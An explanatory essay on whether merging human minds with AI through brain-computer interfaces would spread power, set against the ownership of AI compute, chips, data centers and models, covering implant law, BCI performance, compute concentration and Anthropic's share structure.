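# Owning AI compute and capital versus augmenting individual minds as a source of power

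## The dispute over merging with AI and where power comes from

A neural link, or brain-computer interface, is a device that connects the brain to a computer to record brain activity, stimulate the brain, or both. Engineers build these devices mainly for people with paralysis and other neurological conditions, but some of the people who fund the work expect AI to outgrow human intelligence and want humans to join with it. Silicon Valley circles call this "the Merge", according to *The Merge*, Vance's LIFE magazine story about the first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink.

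Advocates of merging with AI say that if many people can think with AI, no single AI, company or ruler can dominate them. Critics reply that power over AI comes from owning the chips, data centers and models, and that people who augment their minds with rented AI still depend on its owner.

### The promise

The blogger Tim Urban described the promise of merging with AI most fully in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 Wait But Why essay of about 38,000 words. The essay draws on long conversations with Elon Musk, Neuralink's founder, who told Urban he feared that a small group might monopolize AI or that humans might lose control of it altogether.

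Urban uses Lincoln's phrase "of the people, by the people, for the people" to explain Musk's response. OpenAI, which Musk and Sam Altman had helped found as a nonprofit lab, would make AI "by" and "for" the people by publishing its breakthroughs, so that many groups could build powerful AI at about the same time. Neuralink would make AI "of" the people by giving each person an AI as a third layer of mind, on top of the cortex and the older, emotional limbic system. People would experience the AI's ideas as their own.

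Much of this depends on bandwidth. People type slowly on a phone with two thumbs, and Musk reasoned that an AI with so slow a partner would end up acting alone. A much faster connection would bind person and AI so tightly that their goals would not diverge. Urban adds that if millions of people each direct a small piece of the world's AI, they will act as checks on one another, because anyone who tries to do harm on a mass scale will run into others just as strong. Musk said that "if everyone's from planet Krypton, that's great", whereas a lone Superman with Hitler's personality is a problem. He hoped for "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future".

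Urban describes the implant mainly as a response to the risk of a runaway AI, while OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AI monopoly. OpenAI no longer serves that purpose, because it is now a for-profit public benefit corporation and sells access to its strongest models instead of publishing them.

Urban's step from having an implant to owning the AI depends on the word "belong". He writes that "extensions of the people by definition belong to the people". This could be right about how the AI would feel to its user, since an AI that answered as fast as memory might well seem like part of oneself. But Urban also says that this AI would be "cloud-based", so it would run in a data center on chips that a company legally owns. The company could cut off a person's access to the AI, which it could not do with their limbic system. Urban recognizes the danger in general terms, comparing advanced AI to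 a magic wand that might give "whoever owned it immense, unbreakable power over everyone else". His account of Musk's plan leaves open who would own the AI when it runs in the cloud and connects to someone's brain.

The same gap appears in newer versions. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a morning in 2027 at Conduit, the startup she has joined. She wears a headband that requires no surgery and glances at some plots. Conduit's model turns her half-formed reactions into instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which redraws the plots while she makes coffee. She expects AI of this kind to be "a natural, joyful extension of you". But the process depends on both Conduit and OpenAI, and either company could cut off an ordinary customer's access.

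### Ownership, control and access

Power is the ability to get what one wants when others want something else. Leverage is power that comes from being able to withhold something another party needs. Ownership is legal title to an asset, including the right to decide any use that contracts don't cover. Control is the practical ability to direct the asset. Access is permission to use an asset someone else owns, on terms the owner may change or end.

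In a gym, ownership, control and access belong to different people. Investors own the building and the machines. A manager controls them. She sets the opening hours, picks the equipment and can bar members. Members have access as long as they pay and the gym stays open.

Some cognitive augmentation (raising a person's mental performance by technical means) lasts after the person loses access to the technology. A person can learn algebra from an AI and still know it after their account closes. Most of what Urban describes is more like driving a forklift, since the driver can lift a ton only while the forklift is there.

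Altman described a mild case in October 2026. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he recalled the day Codex went down at OpenAI. The host, John Collison, joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. Altman answered that they hadn't entirely, but that the outage had made people wonder what they would do if they couldn't. The tool had broken and nobody had withdrawn it, but skilled programmers at the company that owns it noticed how much they relied on it.

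### The case for ownership

The opposing claim is that power comes from owning compute (chips and the data centers that run them) and AI capital more broadly, including trained models and the companies and funds that own them. A handful of firms hold most of the compute. They can raise prices, ration capacity, alter their models or close accounts, and customers who rely on a model for much of their thinking have more to lose than those who use it for minor tasks.

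Komando (2026), in *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, gives a blunter, popular version, describing the merge's promoters as men who "already own your feed, your search box and your AI". That is an overstatement, because the three men are Musk, Altman and the investor Peter Thiel, and none of them runs Google. But the worry about who already holds the assets is the right one to examine.

Better support comes from the people building neural links and AI. Musk told Tablet magazine's podcast in December 2026 that he had started OpenAI because Google held most of the world's top AI talent, computing power and money, and nobody could counterbalance it (Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026, in Chinese translation). Computing power and money are capital. Talent is ability, which supports the other side, although Google held the talent by paying it. Musk looked for influence in a lab of his own, and in October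 he explained to his biographer Walter Isaacson why he builds AI after years of warning about it. He said, in the same Huxiu translation, that no one person could stop the race and that taking part might at least give him a practical way to correct the models at their base.

Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and was its president until early 2021, says in an interview with Nuwer (2026), *Max Hodak*, that the biggest scientific experiments are becoming much more capital-intensive. He says modern research takes large teams and equipment with a global supply chain, rather than "a genius scientist alone at a bench". If so, doubling the intellect of a scientist who has no laboratory may achieve less than hoped. All these remarks are interview opinions, not measurements, and people who raise capital for a living have some incentive to believe that capital matters.

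The ownership claim, as critics usually put it, is also incomplete, because renting does not by itself make anyone dependent. Many companies rent their offices and servers and still grow powerful, because they could move. How dependent a renter is depends on its outside option, which is what it would get if the deal broke down. A user who can switch among ten similar AI services has little to fear from any one of them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, improve the outside option further, although someone still owns the hardware. So the critics need to show not only that someone else has legal title to the AI, but also that few can supply it and that users can't easily do without it.

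### What Musk and Altman say now

Altman's argument for merging with AI differs from Musk's, though people often cite both as prophets of the merge. Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He wanted everyone on one team and did not argue that merging would spread power among individuals. His merge also didn't require electrodes, since becoming very close friends with a chatbot would count.

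He also thought the merge had already begun, with phones that direct people's behavior and algorithms that "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for". This would mean users are merging with systems whose goals someone else chooses, which is close to what the critics fear. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, makes the same observation but complains that many people are growing inured to a push to digitize everything, including humanity.

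Altman has since acted on the idea. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* traces his interest in brain-computer interfaces from the 2017 post to Merge Labs, a startup that competes with Neuralink. OpenAI invested in Merge Labs in January 2026, in a seed round that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts at about $250 million. OpenAI led the round, and Altman takes part in the venture in a personal capacity, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A leading supplier of AI therefore owns part of a company trying to build brain-computer links. On Cheeky Pint, Altman voiced the public's fear of a future with no job and no "control, or choice, or freedom", and faulted his industry for explaining poorly why the technology is worth its risks.

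Musk's position has moved further, though he still advertises enhanced abilities. In June he reportedly promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities" (The News International, *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities*, 2026). A month later he told The Economist that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humanity in roughly five years (Népszava, *Elon Musk*, 2026). He also doubted that humans would be in control in ten, according to a forum user's summary of the interview (SmokingJoe, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). Talking to Isaacson, he compared humanity's prospects to those of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In the December interview he said that machine intelligence might exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and that even trillions of people could not keep up. He added that humans with greatly enhanced brains would still have a role as a last safety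 backstop.

That is far from billions of symbiotes deciding the future together. It also weakens the merger argument on its own terms. If the ratio is anything like a million to one, the biological brain contributes almost nothing to the raw capacity of a merged mind, and what a person can do depends on how much compute they can use. Two people with identical implants but very different budgets would be very unequal. The brain might still supply the goals, which was the more attractive part of Musk's idea, but then the merged person needs assurance that the machine part will keep running and keep serving those goals.

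Musk's newer proposal for checks and balances fits this picture because it relies on companies, rather than augmented individuals, to check one another. According to SmokingJoe's summary, he wants competing labs to review each other's most capable models for a week or two before release.

His forecasts deserve some skepticism. In 2017 he told Urban that people without disabilities could be using implants in eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* flatly said this would not happen. The ten years end in 2027, and Neuralink still designs its implants for patients with neurological impairments. Some writers continue to make the original case without him. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* presents an accelerated fusion of humans and machines as one of the breakthroughs people will need to keep their collective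 grasp on the world.

### Other sources of power

Power has sources besides ability and capital. In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four. Ideological power comes from shaping meaning and norms, economic power from organizing production and exchange, military power from organized force, and political power from the state's central regulation of a territory. They overlap, but none reduces to the others. The owner of a data center has economic power, but a government can tax the building or take it over, an army can destroy it, and whoever runs a popular feed or a church can influence what even the cleverest users want.

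Mann also distinguished the power some people have over others from the power people gain jointly by cooperating. Augmentation could enormously increase joint power, through new medicines and cheaper goods, without changing who has power over whom.

Mann argues that the many so often obey the few because they lack an organization of their own, while the few run the organizations that everybody already lives in. A lack of intelligence has little to do with it. This weakens the merger argument, because making individuals smarter doesn't by itself organize them. A better version of the argument is that merging could help people organize. Urban describes people in four different countries thinking together as a group without an external device. A link that made organizing that easy might give ordinary people what Mann thought they were missing, provided that whoever runs the network lets them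 use it this way.

### The steps of the merger argument

The merger argument needs five claims, and any of them could fail.

1. The link raises ability. The fair comparison is with someone who uses the same AI through a keyboard and a screen. If the AI does most of the work, the link may save its user a few seconds of typing and little else.
2. Everyone can have it. Musk's Krypton only works if the powers are widespread and roughly equal. An implant that reached the rich ten years early would produce the lone Superman he was worried about.
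3. Users control it. They, and not the supplier, decide what the AI part of their mind does, and no one else can switch it off or quietly change it.
4. Ability yields income and bargaining power. If everyone improves by the same amount, no one gains an edge over a neighbor, so the gain has to show up in dealings with employers and with the owners of AI.
5. Income and bargaining power yield political power.

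A chain of five claims can be unlikely to hold even when each claim is likely. If, for illustration, each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. But the argument may not need every claim. Citizens can vote and organize without being rich, so augmentation that improved their judgment or their ability to act together could give them more political power without first raising their wages.

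The ownership claim also holds only if owners can withhold the AI in practice, users lack a decent alternative, and governments leave owners free to press their advantage. If a state guaranteed everyone a supply of AI on fixed terms, as many states do with water and electricity, a person could spend their life renting AI that made up half their mind without having to take orders from anyone as a result.

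## What a neural link connects and who owns each part

Synchron has already connected its brain implant to other companies' computers and AI models. If a woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, uses the implant to answer a text message, she may rely on technology owned by several companies. A person whose mind was merged with AI might likewise depend on several owners.

### From the brain to the data center and back

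The woman's electrodes sit on a Stentrode, a mesh tube that doctors thread through the jugular vein and expand inside a blood vessel near the motor cortex, which controls movement. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) describes how the signal travels from there. When she tries to move, the electrodes pick up electrical activity through the vessel wall. An internal wire carries the signal to implanted electronics, which transmit it to external equipment, where decoder software turns it into a click. A protocol that Apple announced in 2025 lets an iPhone or iPad accept that click as ordinary input.

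She asks an OpenAI model, which Synchron added in 2024, to suggest replies rather than spelling one out letter by letter. The request travels over the internet to a data center, where the model drafts a few replies. They appear on her screen, and she picks one with another click.

The AI comes in late in the process, and the user sees its answer. Nobody yet receives an AI model's answers as thoughts. Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink implant, has a device that reads the movements he intends and sends them wirelessly to a computer. Any AI he consults runs elsewhere, although Vance writes of him as someone who would have AI "fused right into his brain". Some implants do send signals inward, such as cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve. Surgeons have placed more than a million of these, according to *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026).

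Ownership usually divides along this route:

| Part | Who normally holds title | Who can update or disable it | What the patient keeps if the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes and implant electronics | Unsettled: perhaps the patient, perhaps the company | The manufacturer, or a surgeon who removes them | Hardware in the body, which may not work |
| Decoder software | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | At most, a license to the last version |
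| Phone or computer | The patient, unless a trial lends it | The maker of the operating system | The device and its other uses |
| Network | A telecom company | The telecom company | A router |
| Data center | A cloud or AI company | Its owner | Nothing |
| AI model | An AI company | The AI company, unless the patient runs a downloaded copy | Saved answers, or an open-weight copy |
| Screen and speaker | The patient | The maker of the operating system | The device |
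| Stimulator, if there is one | Unsettled, like the recording implant | The manufacturer and the patient's doctors | Hardware in the body, which may not work |

Even a single row can have several owners. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech, a startup that wants to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery, will license its chips from another company, Butterfly Network.

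Some parts of a neural link don't need the data center. Synchron has worked with Nvidia to process brain signals on a computer near the patient, so a user with that setup who lost her internet connection would lose the suggested replies but could still click.

The parts also differ in how easily she could replace them. She can buy another phone. Because her request to the AI is plain text, Synchron could send it to a different company's model. Replacing the implant takes another operation. Bashkansky expects that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to read Conduit's encoded brain signals directly, with no text in between. That might be faster and capture more of what the user means. But users would find it harder to leave, because any language model can read text but only one trained on Conduit's encoding could read the signals.

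### Who owns an implant

There is little law on who owns an implant. A British government notice from 1983 says that an implant becomes the patient's property once implanted, remains so if it is later removed, and normally passes to her estate when she dies. The UK's medicines regulator has repeated this. But Quigley and Ayihongbe (2018), in *Everyday Cyborgs*, doubt that the notice has any firm basis in law, and they found that no court had tested the question.

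People in clinical trials also depend on the terms of the study. According to its *Patient Registry*, Neuralink provides the device, surgery and care for free and lets participants withdraw at any time. In return, it asked participants in its first human trial for at least two one-hour sessions a week, then five years of follow-up with 20 visits (*PRIME Study Brochure*, 2023). Slides published by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describe another implant study with about three days of testing a week for one to ten years. The study plan ends with removal of the implant, and participants are told to expect no direct benefit.

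A right to withdraw doesn't oblige a company to keep the device working for someone who wants to keep using it. Saver and Saver treat abandonment as a separate hazard.

Owning the hardware also doesn't necessarily mean owning the software. McMahon and Kolawole (2025), in *Intellectual property rights over ‘integrated’ medical devices*, explain that European law bars patents on the human body but allows them on devices that go into it. Copyright covers the code. Many makers of devices that contain software add digital locks, which can shut the device down if someone tries to change the code, even to repair it. A patient could own the hardware in her head but have no right to alter its software. She also may not be able to see the data it records. The manufacturer Medtronic, for example, refused to give heart patients direct access to data from their own implants.

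There is a decent case for letting the manufacturer keep control. McMahon and Kolawole accept that intellectual property can encourage companies to develop devices. Patients also often need the company's engineers. Some of Arbaugh's electrode threads pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, and his control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink rewrote the software that interprets his signals, and he ended up faster than before (Neuralink, 2024). He could hardly have rewritten it himself, even with legal ownership.

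### What the links can do

For 2026, Saver and Saver count fewer than 200 people with permanent brain-computer interfaces for controlling movement or devices. More than 30 of them have Neuralink's interface. Ten people received Synchron's first-generation device, and one of them has used it for more than five years.

No company in this group is close to selling enhancement to the public. In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. The implant itself remains unapproved, as Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Two weeks earlier, Synchron had stopped enrolling patients in the trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the internal wire. It had found no safety hazard, and the FDA had not ordered it to stop. Huxiu sensibly concludes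 from this that better AI can't make up for a poor signal.

For cursor control, researchers measure speed in bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Neuralink uses a game called Webgrid, in which the player clicks on whichever square of a grid lights up. The usual formula is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) / t,

where N is the number of squares, C the correct clicks, I the incorrect ones and t the time in seconds. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits. Arbaugh had reached 8.0 bits per second by May 2024, or roughly four correct clicks every five seconds. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

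According to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update*, the second participant, Alex, took less than five minutes to start moving a cursor and on his first day beat the best score anyone had set with another company's implant. Britain's first patient moved a cursor the day after surgery, according to UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. Synchron's larger figure, an average "bandwidth" of 233 hertz, is the range of frequencies in the recorded signal and doesn't directly measure how many choices a user can make per second.

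Speech decoding has become much more accurate. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al.) reported decoding a paralyzed woman's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, with 24 percent of the words wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. A year later, *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al.) reported 97.5 percent accuracy for Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, who conversed at about 32 words per minute, compared with around 150 in normal speech. By 2026, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026), his accuracy was 99 percent over two years of daily use without researchers present, and he was working full time.

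Companies are catching up with the university labs. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first person with its implant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, has used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Neuralink has turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the patient's pre-illness voice, though Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still to come. All of this evidence comes from very few people. Tu (2026) warns in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that study groups are small and sometimes overlap, which makes it hard to compare the safety of different designs.

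No implant has raised the cognition of healthy people. The trials enroll patients and try to restore abilities they have lost. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson and colleagues, 2018) probably comes closest. It reports that epilepsy patients' scores on memory tests rose by about a third when researchers stimulated the hippocampus, a region important for memory, through electrodes already there for medical reasons. The cognitive gain was real, but it came in people whose illness often damages memory. Weak electrical stimulation through the scalp, which needs no surgery, has given healthy volunteers small gains in some studies and none in others.

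### Who pays for the links

Investors have paid or promised about $4.3 billion to 31 companies that make implants or related devices, according to PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026). Neuralink accounts for $1.24 billion. Synchron reports raising $345 million from backers that include Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, an Australian government fund and IQT, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Paradromics reports $180 million, some of it federal money. Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in its seed round, hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue.

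In China, the index lists $127 million for Neuracle, $121 million for StairMed and $120 million for NeuroXess. StairMed's total excludes about $210 million more, reported in October, because PL Neuro couldn't establish what that sum covered. The Chinese companies may give patients an alternative to American suppliers, but they too belong to their investors, and patients don't become shareholders by getting an implant.

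### How fast can a person think?

Musk's argument to Urban for a neural link began with how slowly people type with their thumbs. Zheng and Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, think the bottleneck is in the brain. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They get figures of the same order for people who memorize decks of cards, solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded or play fast video games. The senses take in something like a billion bits per second, so nearly all of that information is lost before a person makes a decision. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through a link at about 10 bits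 per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), object that this figure leaves out most of what the brain does. A person who trips and recovers coordinates dozens of muscles without thinking about it, and counting that work would give a far higher number. They are right about the brain as a whole. But the merger argument depends on people deciding what they want from an AI and understanding what it tells them, and fast reflexes don't obviously help with either.

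The figure of 10 bits per second is also uncertain. Coupé and colleagues, in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), put speech at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, because they estimated its predictability differently. This fourfold difference matters to anyone designing an implant, but less to Musk's argument, which depends on the link being enormously faster than talking.

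A better reply is that a link could pick up things people never bother to express, like the half-formed reactions in Bashkansky's imagined morning. This could save a lot of effort even at 10 bits per second. But the model would have to guess much of the detail in each instruction, and a good model might guess something similar from her face, her notes and a grunt.

### Compared with a phone

A neural link can greatly improve a paralyzed person's life. Before his implant, Arbaugh had to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth. Harrell can now hold a job, which gives him income and some control over his own life. These changes should count as gains in power, even though other people own the equipment.

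A healthy person with a phone can already talk to the same AI models as someone with a neural link, and for now can do it faster. Future links may be faster than typing or speaking, and would work silently and with both hands full. The benefit depends on the task. If someone takes 30 seconds to dictate a request that takes an AI agent ten minutes, an instantaneous link would shorten the whole job by less than 5 percent. It would help more with work that needs constant back-and-forth, such as design or live conversation. Either way, most of the extra ability comes from the model, which the person with the phone can also use.

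### If the tool is part of the mind

Urban's claim that extensions of people belong to them is related to a respected argument in philosophy. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. To get to a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. They suggest, more tentatively, that it also matters that he endorsed each entry when he wrote it down.

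A rented AI passes some of these tests better than others. A neural link could make it constantly available, as long as the network is up and the account is active. It is less clear that users should trust it without checking, since models make mistakes and their owners can change them overnight. A rented AI does worst on prior endorsement, because it mostly produces answers its user has never seen. An AI that retrieves a user's own notes looks much more like Otto's notebook than one that writes the user's legal strategy.

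Adams and Aizawa argue in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that something can constantly affect a person's thinking without being part of it. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that a device can be part of a person's mind, that wouldn't give the person title to it, because existing law treats people and things separately. Quigley and Ayihongbe cite a British case about a man who pushed his fingers against the inside of his jacket to imitate a gun. The House of Lords held that he did not possess an imitation firearm, because a person's fingers are not a thing he can possess.

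By the same logic, an implant that became legally part of the body might stop being property. The patient wouldn't own it, but the company couldn't repossess it either. Damage to it could then count as injury, which courts take more seriously. Under the English sentencing rules that Quigley and Ayihongbe describe, significant criminal damage could bring 12 weeks in custody, while some assaults causing actual bodily harm could bring 51 weeks. American law has mostly treated such devices as property. Brookings' *Our Cyborg Future* (2016) describes a quadriplegic veteran whose mobility device an airline destroys. He has few rights beyond compensation for damaged property, and may wait months for a replacement.

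Some implant users already think of the connection in personal terms. The Record quotes Buckwalter, whose Caltech implants record from five areas of his brain, as saying that researchers "have a piece of me there". His claim is plausible for the electrodes in his cortex and perhaps for a decoder tuned to his neurons. It is much harder to extend to a data center, where the same chips serve one customer after another and the same model answers millions of people. Those people can't each hold exclusive title to the chips or the model on the grounds that they are part of their mind.

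The extended mind argument could support a limit on what the owner of a data center may do with it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. A legislature that agreed could let the owner keep the data center but make it a serious offense to cut off, without warning, someone who uses it to think.

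## Who owns and controls the chips, data centers and models

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google leads, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

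OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Someone who relied on either company's model through an implant would depend on a company that itself rents its compute. Some of these suppliers also compete with their customers. Google has its own frontier lab, Google DeepMind, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that much of Google's compute goes to outside customers and other parts of the company.

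### How good the figures are

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI uses sales to estimate how many chips each maker has delivered and how many went to each buyer. Nvidia, the largest chip designer, has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to split that half among the big buyers, then checks the result against the buyers' reported spending on equipment.

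Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit calculations each can do per second compared with Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch warns that this measure doesn't reflect differences in what chips are good at.

Epoch runs its model many times with different plausible inputs and publishes a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. That range doesn't account for some problems with the data. The count leaves out chips smuggled into China and includes chips that may not be used until months after delivery. Epoch also assigns ownership informally, because outside investors own part of some data centers and lenders hold others as collateral. Epoch's newsletter puts the five companies' share of the world's compute at about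 two thirds, rather than 71 percent. Both estimates show the same slow rise, which is probably more reliable than either percentage.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of market shares, a monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If Google has 25 percent of AI compute and the other four large owners split another 46 percent equally, the five contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154. The true total is higher, because the four aren't equal and other owners add something, but it is probably still below 1,800, as in a market with a few big rivals and no monopolist. But renters have less choice than this suggests, because Meta has no cloud division and keeps its chips for itself.

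*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports which countries AI clusters are in, which Epoch's data don't show. It covers about 500 large clusters, with about 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. Companies' share of the performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and stops in early 2025. Companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do, so the private share may be larger.

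Control of a data center depends on more than which country it is in. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask where the data center is, where its owner is from, and where the designer of its chips is from. For example, a French hospital might rent computing power from a data center near Paris that Amazon owns and fills with Nvidia chips. French police can enter the building, but Amazon and Nvidia are both subject to American law.

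In June 2025, The New York Times reported data from three researchers who surveyed nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. American companies ran 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. A single chip designer supplies almost all of this infrastructure, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The survey counts sites, not chips, so a small hub counts as much as a huge one, and it leaves out the private data centers of companies like Meta. Cloud and AI companies now sell governments "sovereign" AI packages, but Stanford HAI found that these often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it.

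### Where one company can stop the rest

Brookings (2026) finds choke points at every stage of AI production, from minerals and energy to models and skilled people. The narrowest are in chipmaking. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that do this. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors. That share alone would score about 8,100 on the concentration measure above.

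Nvidia designs most AI processors but owns no chip factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the stacked, very fast memory that these processors need. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centers and rent them to model developers.

Companies near the end of this chain have more alternatives to any one supplier than companies near the start. A user can switch models, and a model developer can rent from another cloud, at some expense. Google gets about three quarters of its compute from chips it designed itself, so it is largely independent of Nvidia. But TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and TSMC can buy its most advanced lithography machines only from ASML.

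ASML has few customers for its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and would lose a large part of its sales by cutting off TSMC, so it can't simply dictate terms. It also depends on the German company Zeiss for mirrors and on its own American subsidiary for light sources. Its monopoly may not be permanent. China's SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei with older lithography machines, though at higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced a working chip.

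Suppliers have also begun to buy shares in their customers. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had sold about $26 billion of stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners as it went public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of this stock. These shares carry no vote on ordinary matters.

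### Owning a company without controlling it

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the split between ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance and concluded that managers controlled 44 percent of them, because the shares were too scattered for any owner to direct the company. In others, a legal device gave control to people who owned very little. The bank Dillon, Read controlled the carmaker Dodge Brothers, a $130 million business, with less than $2.25 million of voting stock, which was less than 2 percent of the money invested.

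Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to go public, offers the public Class A shares with one vote each but limits them to a combined 49.9 percent of the general vote. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 percent. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that share belongs to a company of seven co-founders, pays them nothing, and keeps its voting power however much new stock Anthropic issues. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

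The seven founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figures. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake. If they do, they will hold a majority of the general vote with about 2 percent of the stock, much as Dillon, Read did.

They still won't choose most of the board, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. The trust's existing trustees pick new trustees.

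| Who holds the shares | Claim on profits | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| The public (Class A) | Yes | Very little while the founders agree |
| Seven founders (Class F) | None from this share | Most general votes, including three directors |
| The trust (Class T) | None | Four directors |
| Amazon, Google and other partners (Class N) | Yes | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| Employees (Class E) | None to speak of | Certain specified protections |

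The trust is weaker than its four seats suggest. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, it has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it influences the company mainly through the directors it picks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Their special share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

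Members of the public who buy Anthropic stock can resell it and get a share of any profits the company pays out. They can't choose a director, vote down a merger that the founders want, or decide who may use Claude. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". If the founders fail to reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. This could happen only if someone abstained or left, because the seven founders always produce a majority when they all vote yes or no.

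She does have some legal protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce that duty if together they own $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation. At the offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares.

Arrangements like this have become common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41 percent of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a narrow majority of the votes at Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent at Meta. So buying shares can spread the profits from AI widely while leaving control with a handful of people. But at Amazon and Microsoft, each share has one vote and nobody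 comes close to a majority.

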